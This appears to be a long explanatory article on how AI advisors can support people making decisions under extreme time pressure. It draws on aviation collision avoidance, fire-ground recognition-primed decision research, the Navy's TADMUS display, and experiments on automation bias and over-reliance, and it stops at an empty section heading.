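# How an AI Advisor Should Behave When a Human Must Decide Under Extreme Time Pressure

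## What makes a decision time-critical, and what an advisor can say

A decision is time-critical when someone must make it soon, before it loses most of its value or events make it by default. Pilots, trauma surgeons, warship officers and engineers on call for a failing computer system all face such decisions, and some of them now have an AI system at hand. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes AI entering missile defence and counter-drone work, where commanders may have only seconds to decide. An AI system is an advisor if it gives the person information or advice and leaves the action to them. Its job is to be right and to fit its answers to what a hurried person can take in, check and use. A correct answer that comes in the wrong form or ten seconds late may only distract them.

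### Time pressure

The time budget is the time left before a decision loses most of its value or is made by default. The difficulty of the decision depends on how this budget compares with the work required. Twenty seconds is plenty for choosing a motorway exit but far too little for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load*, defined time pressure as the time a person needs to process the required information divided by the time allowable for the decision. They tested this ratio in a simulated air traffic control task. In their model, it determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform. *Operator work load*, which tested three workload measures on a large interactive computer system, also found the ratio of time required to time allowed usable, as were the operators'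 own ratings of time stress.

If someone needs 30 seconds to read and compare the instruments and has 60, the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.5. If they have only 20 seconds, the ratio is 1.5, and a third of the reading goes undone unless they speed up and risk mistakes. An advisor reduces the time needed by taking over some of the work, but adds to it by giving the person advice to read. It can sometimes also suggest a step that gives the person more time.

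In a real emergency nobody knows either number exactly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) builds this into its 2022 method for estimating how often plant staff will fail at a task. The method splits the probability of failure, P, into two parts:

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

P_c is the chance of a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating, assuming there is enough time. P_t is the chance that there isn't, which analysts calculate from the probability distributions of time required and time available. The spread of those distributions matters as well as their averages. Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds on average and has 90 on average, and that the two times vary independently, each along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The average time required is only two thirds of the average time available, yet the operator would run out of time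 in about 14 percent of cases. An advisor that adds 15 seconds of reading and saves no time elsewhere would raise that to about 30 percent, however good its advice is.

The NRC treats felt time pressure as a separate influence on performance because it depends on how people perceive their situation, and that perception may not match reality. People can rush when they have ten minutes and dawdle when they have only one. An advisor can therefore help by reporting how much time remains.

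### Three clocks

Avoiding a mid-air collision is the best-documented example of a decision that must be made in seconds. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in 1981 to develop a system that could recommend climbs and descents to the crew. The resulting system, TCAS, long predates today's AI, but in most cockpits it is an advisor, since it gives spoken advice and the pilot flies the aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, gives the timings in its *ACAS Guide* (2025). A "traffic advisory", which announces that another aircraft is near, typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. A "resolution advisory", which tells the pilot how to climb or descend, typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before. The pilot should start responding within 5 seconds, and the change of pitch for a new vertical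 speed of 1,500 feet a minute takes about 5 more. If the resolution advisory comes only 15 seconds ahead, about 10 of those seconds can pass before the aircraft has settled into its new path. If the system reverses or strengthens its instruction, the pilot has two and a half seconds to start responding.

A trauma team treating a heavily bleeding patient has minutes to decide. The team leader can ask a question and hear the answer, or ask a colleague to look at the same scan, but nobody will have time to read a page of reasoning.

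A server outage or a corporate emergency may last an hour or more, and the harm usually builds steadily instead of arriving all at once. An engineer has time to check a suspicion against the logs before acting on it, and an executive has time to call a lawyer. But a long emergency can also include decisions that must be made much faster. Two hours into an outage, an engineer may have one minute to disconnect a failing database before it damages its backup. During that minute, the engineer's situation is more like the pilot's than the executive's.

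### Forms of advice

In an invented emergency at a chemical plant, a reactor's temperature is 142 degrees according to its sensor and rising by 4 degrees a minute. At 165 degrees a relief valve will open and vent hot vapour, so the operator has a little under six minutes. Quenching the reactor, which means flooding it with cold liquid, would stop the reaction but ruin the batch. A cooling pump has probably failed, but the temperature sensor may be faulty and the reactor fine.

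| Form of advice | What the advisor says | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Quench the reactor now." | Accept or refuse |
| List of options | "Quench the reactor, start the backup pump, or stop the feed." | Compare and choose |
| Status information | "142 degrees, rising 4 a minute; the relief valve opens at 165." | Think of an action and judge it |
| Statement of uncertainty | "Pump failure, about 70 percent likely; otherwise a faulty sensor." | Decide how much the doubt matters |
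| Holding action | "Stop the feed: it gains ten minutes and you can restart it." | Accept, then use the time |
| Silence | Nothing | Everything |

A recommendation names one action, and it becomes a command when the procedure calls for the person to follow it at once. Status information reports what is happening and leaves the choice of action open. A holding action is a quick, reversible step that limits harm and lengthens the time budget. It is worded like any other recommendation but does less harm if it is wrong. If the sensor turns out to be faulty, stopping the feed loses some production, while quenching the reaction loses the whole batch. A statement of uncertainty usually accompanies one of the other forms, and it also takes time to read.

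Silence belongs on the list because people interpret it. If an advisor has alerted an operator to every pump failure for a year, the operator will take the absence of an alert as evidence that the pumps are running.

The forms can also follow one another within a single emergency. The collision system first gives status information in a traffic advisory, which is meant only to help pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare. EUROCONTROL forbids them to manoeuvre in response to it. If the danger persists, the system issues a command seconds later.

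### Where the forms sit on the scale of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the tasks that can be automated into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Researchers still use this division, and *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, summarises it for military systems. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An advisor, by definition, has no part in carrying out the action.

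In the chemical plant, the reading of 142 degrees comes from the first stage. "The relief valve opens in under six minutes" comes from the second, because it requires projecting the trend. The list of options, the recommendation and the holding action belong to the third. Uncertainty can apply to the second stage (is it the pump?) or to the third (will quenching work in time?), so an advisor that gives one percentage without saying which stage it applies to gives the operator little information. A silent advisor may still be working through the first two stages and have judged that nothing is worth an interruption.

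Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-point scale from 1978 divides the third stage into finer steps. The machine offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. Advisors stop at level 4. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses a related measure, the degree of automation, which rises when a machine gives more help within a stage or helps at later stages. On this measure, a master alarm that signals only that something is wrong ranks below an alarm that identifies the problem, which ranks below one that also advises a response.

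Each step up these scales takes over more of a hurried person's work, but it can also hide detail they need. A summary often leaves out what they would have used to catch a mistake in it. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions with two displays. One gave detailed data with light filtering. The other summarised the same data graphically and added a search that narrowed the possible solutions. The personnel generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but they felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem completely.

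### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. An operator who quenches a healthy reactor on advice based on a broken sensor has over-relied, while one who dismisses the same advice when the pump really has failed has under-relied. Airline pilots also under-rely on advice. According to EUROCONTROL, some disregard a resolution advisory because they believe they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will miss them, although the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

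Both terms describe what happened on one occasion, not how well the person reasoned. Someone who carefully checks wrong advice, finds that the evidence supports it, and follows it has still over-relied by this definition.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, gives the usual division into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Errors of omission are easy to overlook when counting failures, since there was no advice to follow or reject. Van Zyl also cites reviews that find automation bias is more common under time pressure and also occurs among experienced practitioners.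 Training does not fully protect against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interface design contributes to the bias even in pilots.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how missing information can lead to further errors, although Cummings and colleagues cite it as a case of information overload. A relief valve stuck open, and nothing in the control room indicated it. No instrument showed the level of coolant in the core, so the controllers inferred from another gauge that there was enough. Hundreds of alarms went off in a short time. The controllers fixed on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that did not fit.

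### Authority without time

Leaving the decision to a person protects against bad advice only if the person can find out that the advice is bad.

The Patriot missile battery does more than advise, since in automatic mode it fires unless the operator objects. But it shows that a veto is of little use when the operator has too little time to check the machine's decision. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues attribute the system's friendly-fire record at least partly to a poor understanding of human limits. Operators had about 15 seconds to reject the machine's decision. The radar was known to display false targets when other batteries were close by, and 15 seconds was too short both to rule those out and to find out through another channel whether an aircraft was friendly.

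Suppose an advisor is right 90 times in 100, and its user has no time to tell good advice from bad. Following all of the advice produces 10 cases of over-reliance, while rejecting all of it produces 90 cases of under-reliance. Following it at random half the time produces, on average, 5 of the first and 45 of the second. If the two errors are equally harmful, the best policy is to always follow the advice, in which case the person adds nothing. If one error is much worse, as with shooting down a friendly aircraft, rejecting all the advice may be better, but this means rejecting the good advice too. Reducing both errors together requires some way to tell good advice from bad.

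Civil aviation has largely accepted this and favours obedience. EUROCONTROL holds that a pilot "cannot (and should not)" assess in real time whether a resolution advisory is needed, because only later analysis of the data can settle that reliably. Pilots must follow the advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They can still refuse, but according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". The pilot's remaining discretion is narrow but quite usable. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over the advisory, and a pilot can hear a stall warning in a second without having to assess the other aircraft.

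The ratio that defines time pressure also gives a fair test of the person's authority if we divide the time needed to check the advice by the time available. Above 1, the person's control is mostly formal. The time needed to check varies a good deal between people. A veteran may see at a glance that the advice does not fit, through what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a recognition-primed decision, while a newcomer at the same screen, with the same six minutes, would not know where to start checking.

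## How experienced people decide in seconds

Experienced people can judge quickly because a new situation often resembles hundreds they have seen before. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study this skill in real work settings, among firefighters, nurses, naval officers and others who must decide under pressure. This area of research grew out of an interview study of fire commanders.

### Recognition-primed decisions

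Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed and considered at each point where another course was possible. The interviews yielded 156 decision points from 32 incidents. The officers estimated that they had made 78 percent of these decisions in under a minute.

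In over 80 percent of cases, the officers recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew and took the action that went with it. They compared options side by side in fewer than 12 percent. The researchers had expected officers to save time by comparing only two options, a hypothesis they thought radical but which was too conservative. Many officers did not feel that they had decided anything, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves.

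In Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model, a person matches the goals, the visible cues and their likely causes to a familiar type of situation. They then have expectations about what should happen next and a list of actions to consider, starting with the most typical. If there is time, they imagine carrying out the first action. They take it if it seems likely to work, adjust it if it nearly works, and otherwise reject it and consider the next. This gives them an action to take at any point, which they would not have while still comparing several options.

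One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a woman had jumped. She was hanging semi-conscious and face down on the metal supports of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. He first considered the standard rescue harness, which straps on from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, while attaching it from behind would strain her back, so he rejected it. The next standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which goes on from behind and has one buckle. He ordered the crew to use it less than a minute after he arrived.

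The belt was too big for the woman, who was slender, because it is made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. A rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler, but firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools, and the commander never considered one. Through recognition, he came up with a plausible action very quickly, but he didn't search for the best one, and he missed the flaw when he imagined carrying it out.

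Experienced people can also act on a sign that a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the heart of the fire. The water had too little effect, and the house was getting intensely hot but was very quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues credit the mismatch between these cues and the usual pattern of a house fire.

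The evidence has limits. It depends on people's memories of their own thinking, and the researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. They also did not assess whether the officers' decisions were right, and they offered the model as a hypothesis. Later researchers found the same pattern in other fields, including military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

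### When a fast judgement deserves trust

Klein later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues are a reliable guide to what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

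Firefighting largely meets both conditions. So does some nursing. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, however much experience someone has. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician predicted which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

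Neither condition depends on how sure the person feels. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is, even when the information is poor. People also may not notice where their skill ends. A fire commander who is excellent at fighting house fires may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding behaves in a fire.

The two conditions help show when an advisor's judgement should count for more than the expert's. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinical judgement with mechanical prediction, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the rest showed no clear difference. Statistical methods have their largest advantage where cues are weak, because people miss faint regularities and apply the ones they know inconsistently. But an algorithm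 needs, among other things, a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. In an emergency unlike any before it, both the expert and the advisor may be unreliable.

### The quick test

Recognition gives a person something to do at once, but it doesn't tell them whether to pause first. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, call the check that settles this the "quick test". A person should keep thinking only if all three of these conditions hold:

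- the risk of delay is acceptable;
- a mistake made by acting immediately would be costly;
- the situation is unfamiliar or problematic in some way.

If any of the three conditions is not met, the person should probably act. The chemical plant operator with nearly six minutes, a doubtful sensor and a batch to lose meets all three and should think first. With 20 seconds left before the relief valve opens, the operator no longer meets the first condition and should probably act.

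Cohen and colleagues developed the test from interviews with naval officers, and one incident illustrates it. In the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, an aircraft appeared on radar close to a US ship and headed towards it. The aircraft ignored radio warnings, then began to circle. The tactical action officer, who advises the captain on threats, suspected an attack and supposed that the aircraft was circling because its radar had broken. But it was hard to believe that an attacker with a broken radar would stop and circle in plain view. The captain tried another story, in which a friendly pilot with a broken radio was badly flying the triangle that signals a return to the group. This story needed fewer strained assumptions, and it was correct. While he waited, the captain kept watching the aircraft and readied his weapons in case he was wrong.

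Less experienced officers tended to look only at an aircraft's speed, height, range and heading. Experienced officers also asked why this country would attack this ship with this aircraft, and whether the aircraft could have detected the ship. They also estimated the available time more precisely. To teach this kind of questioning, Cohen and colleagues told trainees to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had declared their conclusion wrong, and to explain how the same evidence could have arisen anyway. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested related training with Army officers and found that it did not reduce the officers' confidence in their evaluations.

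### TADMUS

The US Navy's best-known attempt to build an advisor around this research came after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship had Aegis, one of the Navy's most advanced combat systems. A congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress might have contributed, and the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display the programme produced, though it misdates the shoot-down to 1986.

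The designers of a display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who work together on air defence, started by analysing how such officers think. When officers worked out what was happening, 87 percent of their information exchanges involved feature matching, which means comparing events with ones they had seen before. Another 12 percent involved building a story to explain events that didn't match anything familiar. When choosing what to do, they recognised a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94 percent of the time. Naval officers therefore decide much as fire commanders do, although more of their actions come from written rules.

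In simulations with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers confused aircraft with similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some held on to their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. The designers decided that the new display should present the data the ship already had in a form officers could recognise quickly, without filtering it or processing it heavily, and leave as much of the decision to them as possible.

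| Part of the display | What it shows | What it helps officers do |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Positions, identities and threat level of contacts | Find a contact quickly |
| Priority buttons | The most important contacts, reordered as events change | Avoid fixing on one contact |
| Track profile | A contact's past height and distance, with weapon ranges | Recognise what it is doing |
| Track summary | Current data, with an arrow for climbing or descending | Avoid relying on memory |
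| Response manager | Planned actions, when to take them and which are done | Recall the relevant tactic |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, gaps and assumptions | Test a story |

Most of this is status information. The response manager comes closer to a recommendation, since it lists the actions doctrine prescribes and the best time for each.

The basis for assessment is the most unusual part. When an officer suspects that a contact is a threat, it shows the evidence for and against that view, what remains unknown, and what the officer must assume to accept it. For example, an officer who sees that they are assuming the aircraft carries a weapon can send a friendly aircraft to look. The designers intended it to counter the tendency to protect a first impression and to help officers avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft.

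Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team handled two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with its usual equipment alone and two with the new display added, in an order that varied between teams. Observers checked once a minute and found officers attending to the display in 66 percent of checks. Teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario when they had the display. The difference had disappeared by the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the display also took timely defensive action against imminent threats more often and spent less time passing basic data to each other. They issued about as many warnings to other aircraft as they did without it.

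Officers mostly used the parts designed for quick recognition. They used the basis for assessment less, but said it helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. The earlier version had a panel of coloured squares showing how well a contact matched the profile of a known threat. The designers dropped it because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. Experts may prefer to see the features and do the matching themselves, though the test wasn't designed to measure this.

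Eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers lacked the resources to test any part of the display alone, so the gains could have come largely from the height plot or the priority list. The paper reports no count of mistaken attacks, which leaves only the officers' ratings to support the claim that the evidence panel would prevent another Vincennes. The comparison measured what the display added to the teams' usual equipment, and we can't tell from it how a system that simply named an action would have done.

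### Emergency staff and AI in 2026

Two recent field studies examined where AI might fit into emergency medicine, though neither tested an AI system. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States. Nine described some version of falling back on training when a call goes badly, and one said, "we all fall to the level of our training". Twelve held the most basic certification and averaged 2.4 years of experience, which may explain some of this reliance on protocol, but a paramedic made the same point. Hou and colleagues also cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, while their communication and recall got worse.

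Clinicians also described tunnel vision, focusing on the urgent problem and missing other information. The information they received was often wrong, and 19 of the 25 said details became distorted on the way from caller to dispatcher to crew. One had repeatedly gone to calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. An advisor that reads the dispatch notes would start with the same errors, and a firm recommendation before they arrive could entrench the crew's mistaken idea of the emergency. The clinicians also worried about AI's reliability, its grasp of context, its effect on their autonomy and the extra work of using it.

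*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a two-person desk in Wales that sends intensive-care teams to patients by helicopter or road. A researcher spent over 50 hours getting to know the work and then recorded 22 hours of it in detail. Nearly 2,000 emergency calls reach the control centre each day, and the desk sends a team to about 15 of them. The two people exchange information with each other, crews or colleagues every two minutes on average. Much of it comes in updates nobody asked for, which keep both of them aware of the whole situation.

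The staff make three main decisions: which calls on a long, changing list to open, which of those to consider further, and whether to send a team. Wilson and colleagues concluded that an algorithm would help most with the first. This seems sensible, since opening the wrong call wastes a few seconds, while the clinician's knowledge of what a team can do for a patient matters most at the end. The danger is an error of omission, in which staff come to open only the calls the advisor flags and miss others that need a team.

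### What an advisor can give an expert

Klein and colleagues predicted from their interviews that people under time pressure would ignore aids that offer options, or do worse with them, and that aids that help people understand the situation would be useful. TADMUS supports only the second prediction. Testing the first requires experiments that directly compare recommendations with status information.

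The recognition-primed model suggests more specific jobs for an advisor than "describe the situation". Before the expert has recognised anything, the advisor can supply a missing cue, such as whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Once the expert has settled on an explanation, the advisor can watch for what should happen next. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. When it didn't, he realised that the fire was burning further inside. A commander with three other things to watch could lose track of the time, and an advisor could report "Smoke unchanged after 60 seconds."

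Once an expert has chosen an action, one fact about it may be more useful than a list of alternatives. On the overpass, that fact was the size of the ladder belt. The advisor would have to know what the commander was planning, but it could often learn this by hearing the order. The commander would never have thought of the rope from experience, so only a recommendation could have helped there. A recommendation is most likely to help an expert when it names an action outside their habits and is easy to check.

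### Novices and false familiarity

All of this assumes that the person can recognise what they see. A veteran operator who reads "142 degrees, rising 4 a minute" may know which pump has failed, while a newcomer learns only that something is getting hotter. A newcomer will often need a recommendation or a procedure, with status information to explain it.

Even people with long careers can be newcomers to a particular situation. In one incident in Klein's study, a ruptured tank at an oil pumping station produced a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The fire chiefs were veterans but had never seen anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. Commanders compared or invented options in 12 of the 22 decisions at this fire, but in only 17 of the 134 decisions in all the other incidents. The fire took a week to contain, and success came largely from consultants who had fought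 fires of that size and saw at once what to do. An advisor should therefore adapt to the situation as well as the person, and give more direct advice when a veteran faces something new, provided that its own knowledge covers such cases.

A situation that only looks familiar is harder to handle, because the expert feels no need for help. If the advisor has learned from similar cases, it may make the same false match. Its agreement would then make the expert more confident without adding any evidence. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy, redundant evidence tends to produce too much confidence. The most useful message is the fact that doesn't fit. To an operator who is sure that the cooling pump has failed, the advisor might say, "Coolant flow is normal." That takes two seconds to read and suggests that the sensor is faulty.

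An AI advisor can't report every discrepancy. Cohen and colleagues note that in many situations no pattern fits all the evidence, and experienced officers rightly stick with an assessment of threat despite some conflicting signs. An advisor that raised each oddity would use up the time needed to decide. It should raise only those that would change the action, while there is still time to change it.

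### Whether advice wears away expertise

If experts learn by recognising situations and seeing how their judgements turn out, an advisor that always answers first could deprive people of that practice. A junior dispatcher who spends five years accepting the advisor's choice of calls gets little practice at choosing. When a choice turns out well, the dispatcher learns that the advisor was right, but may learn little about which details in the call made it right. The people best able to catch the advisor's mistakes today mostly learned their work without an advisor, and their replacements may not have the same skill.

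This is an inference from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which their paper did not measure. They cite evidence of automation bias, but a lapse of attention during one shift is different from losing a skill over years. Advice could also speed up learning. Researchers identified the signs the neonatal nurses were noticing and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. An advisor that points out a telling sign and later reports what happened to the patient would give a novice the cue and the feedback.

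The form of advice therefore affects the next emergency as well as the present one. With ten seconds left, an advisor should not withhold a good recommendation to teach the person. In simulators, and in slower cases where delay is harmless, the person can commit to a judgement before the advisor gives its own. This keeps them in practice and shows how well they would do if the advisor were wrong or switched off.

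## What time pressure does to the use of machine advice

Someone with ten seconds to decide may follow an advisor's recommendation because there is no time to check it, or ignore it because reading it would take too long. Experiments have produced some evidence for both effects, though in several, time pressure made no measurable difference. Most of the experiments were small, and few participants did the kind of work being tested for a living.

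### Advice as an anchor

In 1974, Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people who start from a suggested answer, or anchor, usually adjust too little away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. If adjusting also takes time, hurried people who see the advisor's answer first should end up closer to it than people with more time. Stopping early can be reasonable, since a slightly better answer may not be worth the delay.

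Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as a formula. When someone chooses between two answers, their odds in favour of the first are:

odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

Each ratio measures how strongly the evidence, the advice or the person's earlier beliefs favour the first answer over the second. If someone weighs all three correctly, each exponent equals 1. In anchoring, β is above 1 and the other two factors count for less.

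Suppose the chemical plant operator starts out thinking a failed pump and a faulty sensor are equally likely. The instruments favour a faulty sensor by 4 to 1. The advisor, which is right 80 percent of the time, reports a failed pump, which favours the pump by 4 to 1. An operator who weighs both correctly should be undecided, because they cancel out. If the operator gives the advice too much weight, with β at 2, the odds become 1/4 × 16, or 4 to 1 for the pump. Haste can have a similar effect by lowering α. If the operator has time to absorb only part of the instrument evidence, with α at 0.5 and β at 1, the odds are 2 to 1 for the pump. An operator who never reads the advice has a β of 0 and stays at 4 to 1 for the sensor.

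An operator may side with the advisor because they anchored on its advice, or because they saw too little evidence and had little else to base a decision on. Only the anchored operator gives the advice too much weight, so a rise in agreement under time pressure doesn't by itself show that people are using advice badly.

van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, offers some evidence for the anchoring account. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human. Van Rossum analysed their choices with a model in which a person gathers evidence from a starting point until there is enough for one answer. Advice mainly shifted the starting point, as an anchor would. With enough time, participants leaned away from AI advice that was right only 60 percent of the time. Time pressure reduced this aversion, but it didn't make them rely more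 on AI advice that was right 80 percent of the time.

### The cost of reading advice

van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, studied what happens when help takes a long time to read. They gave 16 clinical questions to 109 final-year medical students, doctors and nurses. Participants answered from their own knowledge, then answered again using a search engine for medical papers, with 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search. After each question they rated whether they had had enough time. When they felt short of time, searching raised their correct answers from 30.7 to 41.0 percent. When they had time to spare, it raised them from 36.1 to 64.7 percent. Hurried participants also more often changed a right answer to a wrong one.

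This is an extreme case because a search engine leaves nearly all the reading to the user. The comparison also depends on how people rated their time. A hard question can make someone feel rushed and also lead them to a wrong answer, which may explain part of the gap.

When time is short, people can become more inclined to use an aid that takes over work. In a simulation study by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants matching missiles to missions used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, although their strategies did not change significantly.

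### Time to disagree

In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tested anchoring. They trained 47 people, recruited online, to predict whether a student would pass a class from facts such as absences and past failures. They told participants that an AI model was 85 percent accurate, then gave them 36 new cases with the model's predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction in eight cases, chosen because participants probably knew enough to notice the error.

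Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25, so over-reliance fell with more time. Each extra second raised disagreement by an estimated one percentage point or about that, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. In the other cases, disagreement stayed close to 10 percent whatever the time limit.

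A second experiment, with 479 people, makes this result harder to interpret. One group had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On cases where the model was wrong and unsure, this group was right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for people who had the same 25 seconds but no advice. A third group, which saw the advice and had about 18 seconds for every case, scored 36.4 percent. Seeing the wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, while seven extra seconds raised it by only about one.

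The results for the 10-second cases also contradicted those of the first experiment. People agreed with the model in 84 percent of these cases, compared with about 88 percent in groups that averaged 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust the model because they always had the most time when its predictions were least certain. Another group, which also saw whether the model's confidence was high or low, did better on the cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, with 43.8 percent accuracy, but still did far worse than people who had no advice.

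### Relying more and judging worse

Relying more on advice is different from getting worse at telling good advice from bad. For a choice between two answers, Rastogi and colleagues' account of team accuracy reduces to:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is how often the advice is right, r is how often the person follows right advice, and w is how often they follow wrong advice. If haste raises both r and w by 10 points, accuracy changes by 10 × (2a − 1) points. Accuracy therefore rises by more than 8 points if the advice is right 92 percent of the time, but does not change if the advice is right half the time. Haste is clearly harmful when r falls and w does not, or when w rises and r does not.

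Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people from the general public whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

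When participants had 2 seconds to look, their accuracy rose from about 63 percent before the advice to 77.6 percent after it. When they had 10 seconds, it rose from about 68 to 79.8 percent. The advice therefore narrowed the accuracy gap between the two time limits from about 5 points to 2. Participants changed their answers in 17.7 percent of the 2-second trials and 14.8 percent of the 10-second ones, partly because their first answers were worse when they were hurried, so the advice differed from their answers more often.

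Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of system errors that participants accepted. But the system made only two errors at each time limit, too few to rule out a real effect. On those trials, participants' accuracy fell after the advice by 44 percent of its starting value with a 2-second limit and by 31 percent with a 10-second limit.

Participants' own doubt seems to have determined whether they switched to the system's answer. When they had guessed at first, they switched in 30 percent of trials where the system was right and 33 percent where it was wrong. When they had been "definitely" sure, they switched in 6.7 percent of trials in both cases. The photographs had disappeared by then, so participants could check the advice only against their memory.

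*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found that haste made people worse both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting incorrect advice. In the study, 302 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. They first judged each review without help, then saw an AI's answer and confirmed or changed their own. The AI was right on exactly half of the reviews chosen for the study. One group saw only the AI's answer, a second also saw the words that had influenced it, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could justify either answer.

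In one part of the experiment, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Among those who read ChatGPT's explanations, the limit significantly reduced both how often they used correct advice to fix a mistake and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Both rates also fell among participants who saw the highlighted words. Without explanations, time pressure had little effect on how often participants used correct advice to fix a mistake, but they kept correct answers less often when the advice was wrong. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

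The written explanations took the longest to read, which may be why they helped so much less under time pressure, though the experiment didn't test this. People who had them were still the most accurate overall.

Participants rushed more than they had to. They took about 20 seconds when the limit was 30, compared with about 30 seconds when there was no limit. They rushed even though a timer on the screen showed how much time was left, and the timer may have made them more anxious. An advisor that reports the remaining time may therefore need to add that there is enough time to check.

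### When haste does not increase reliance

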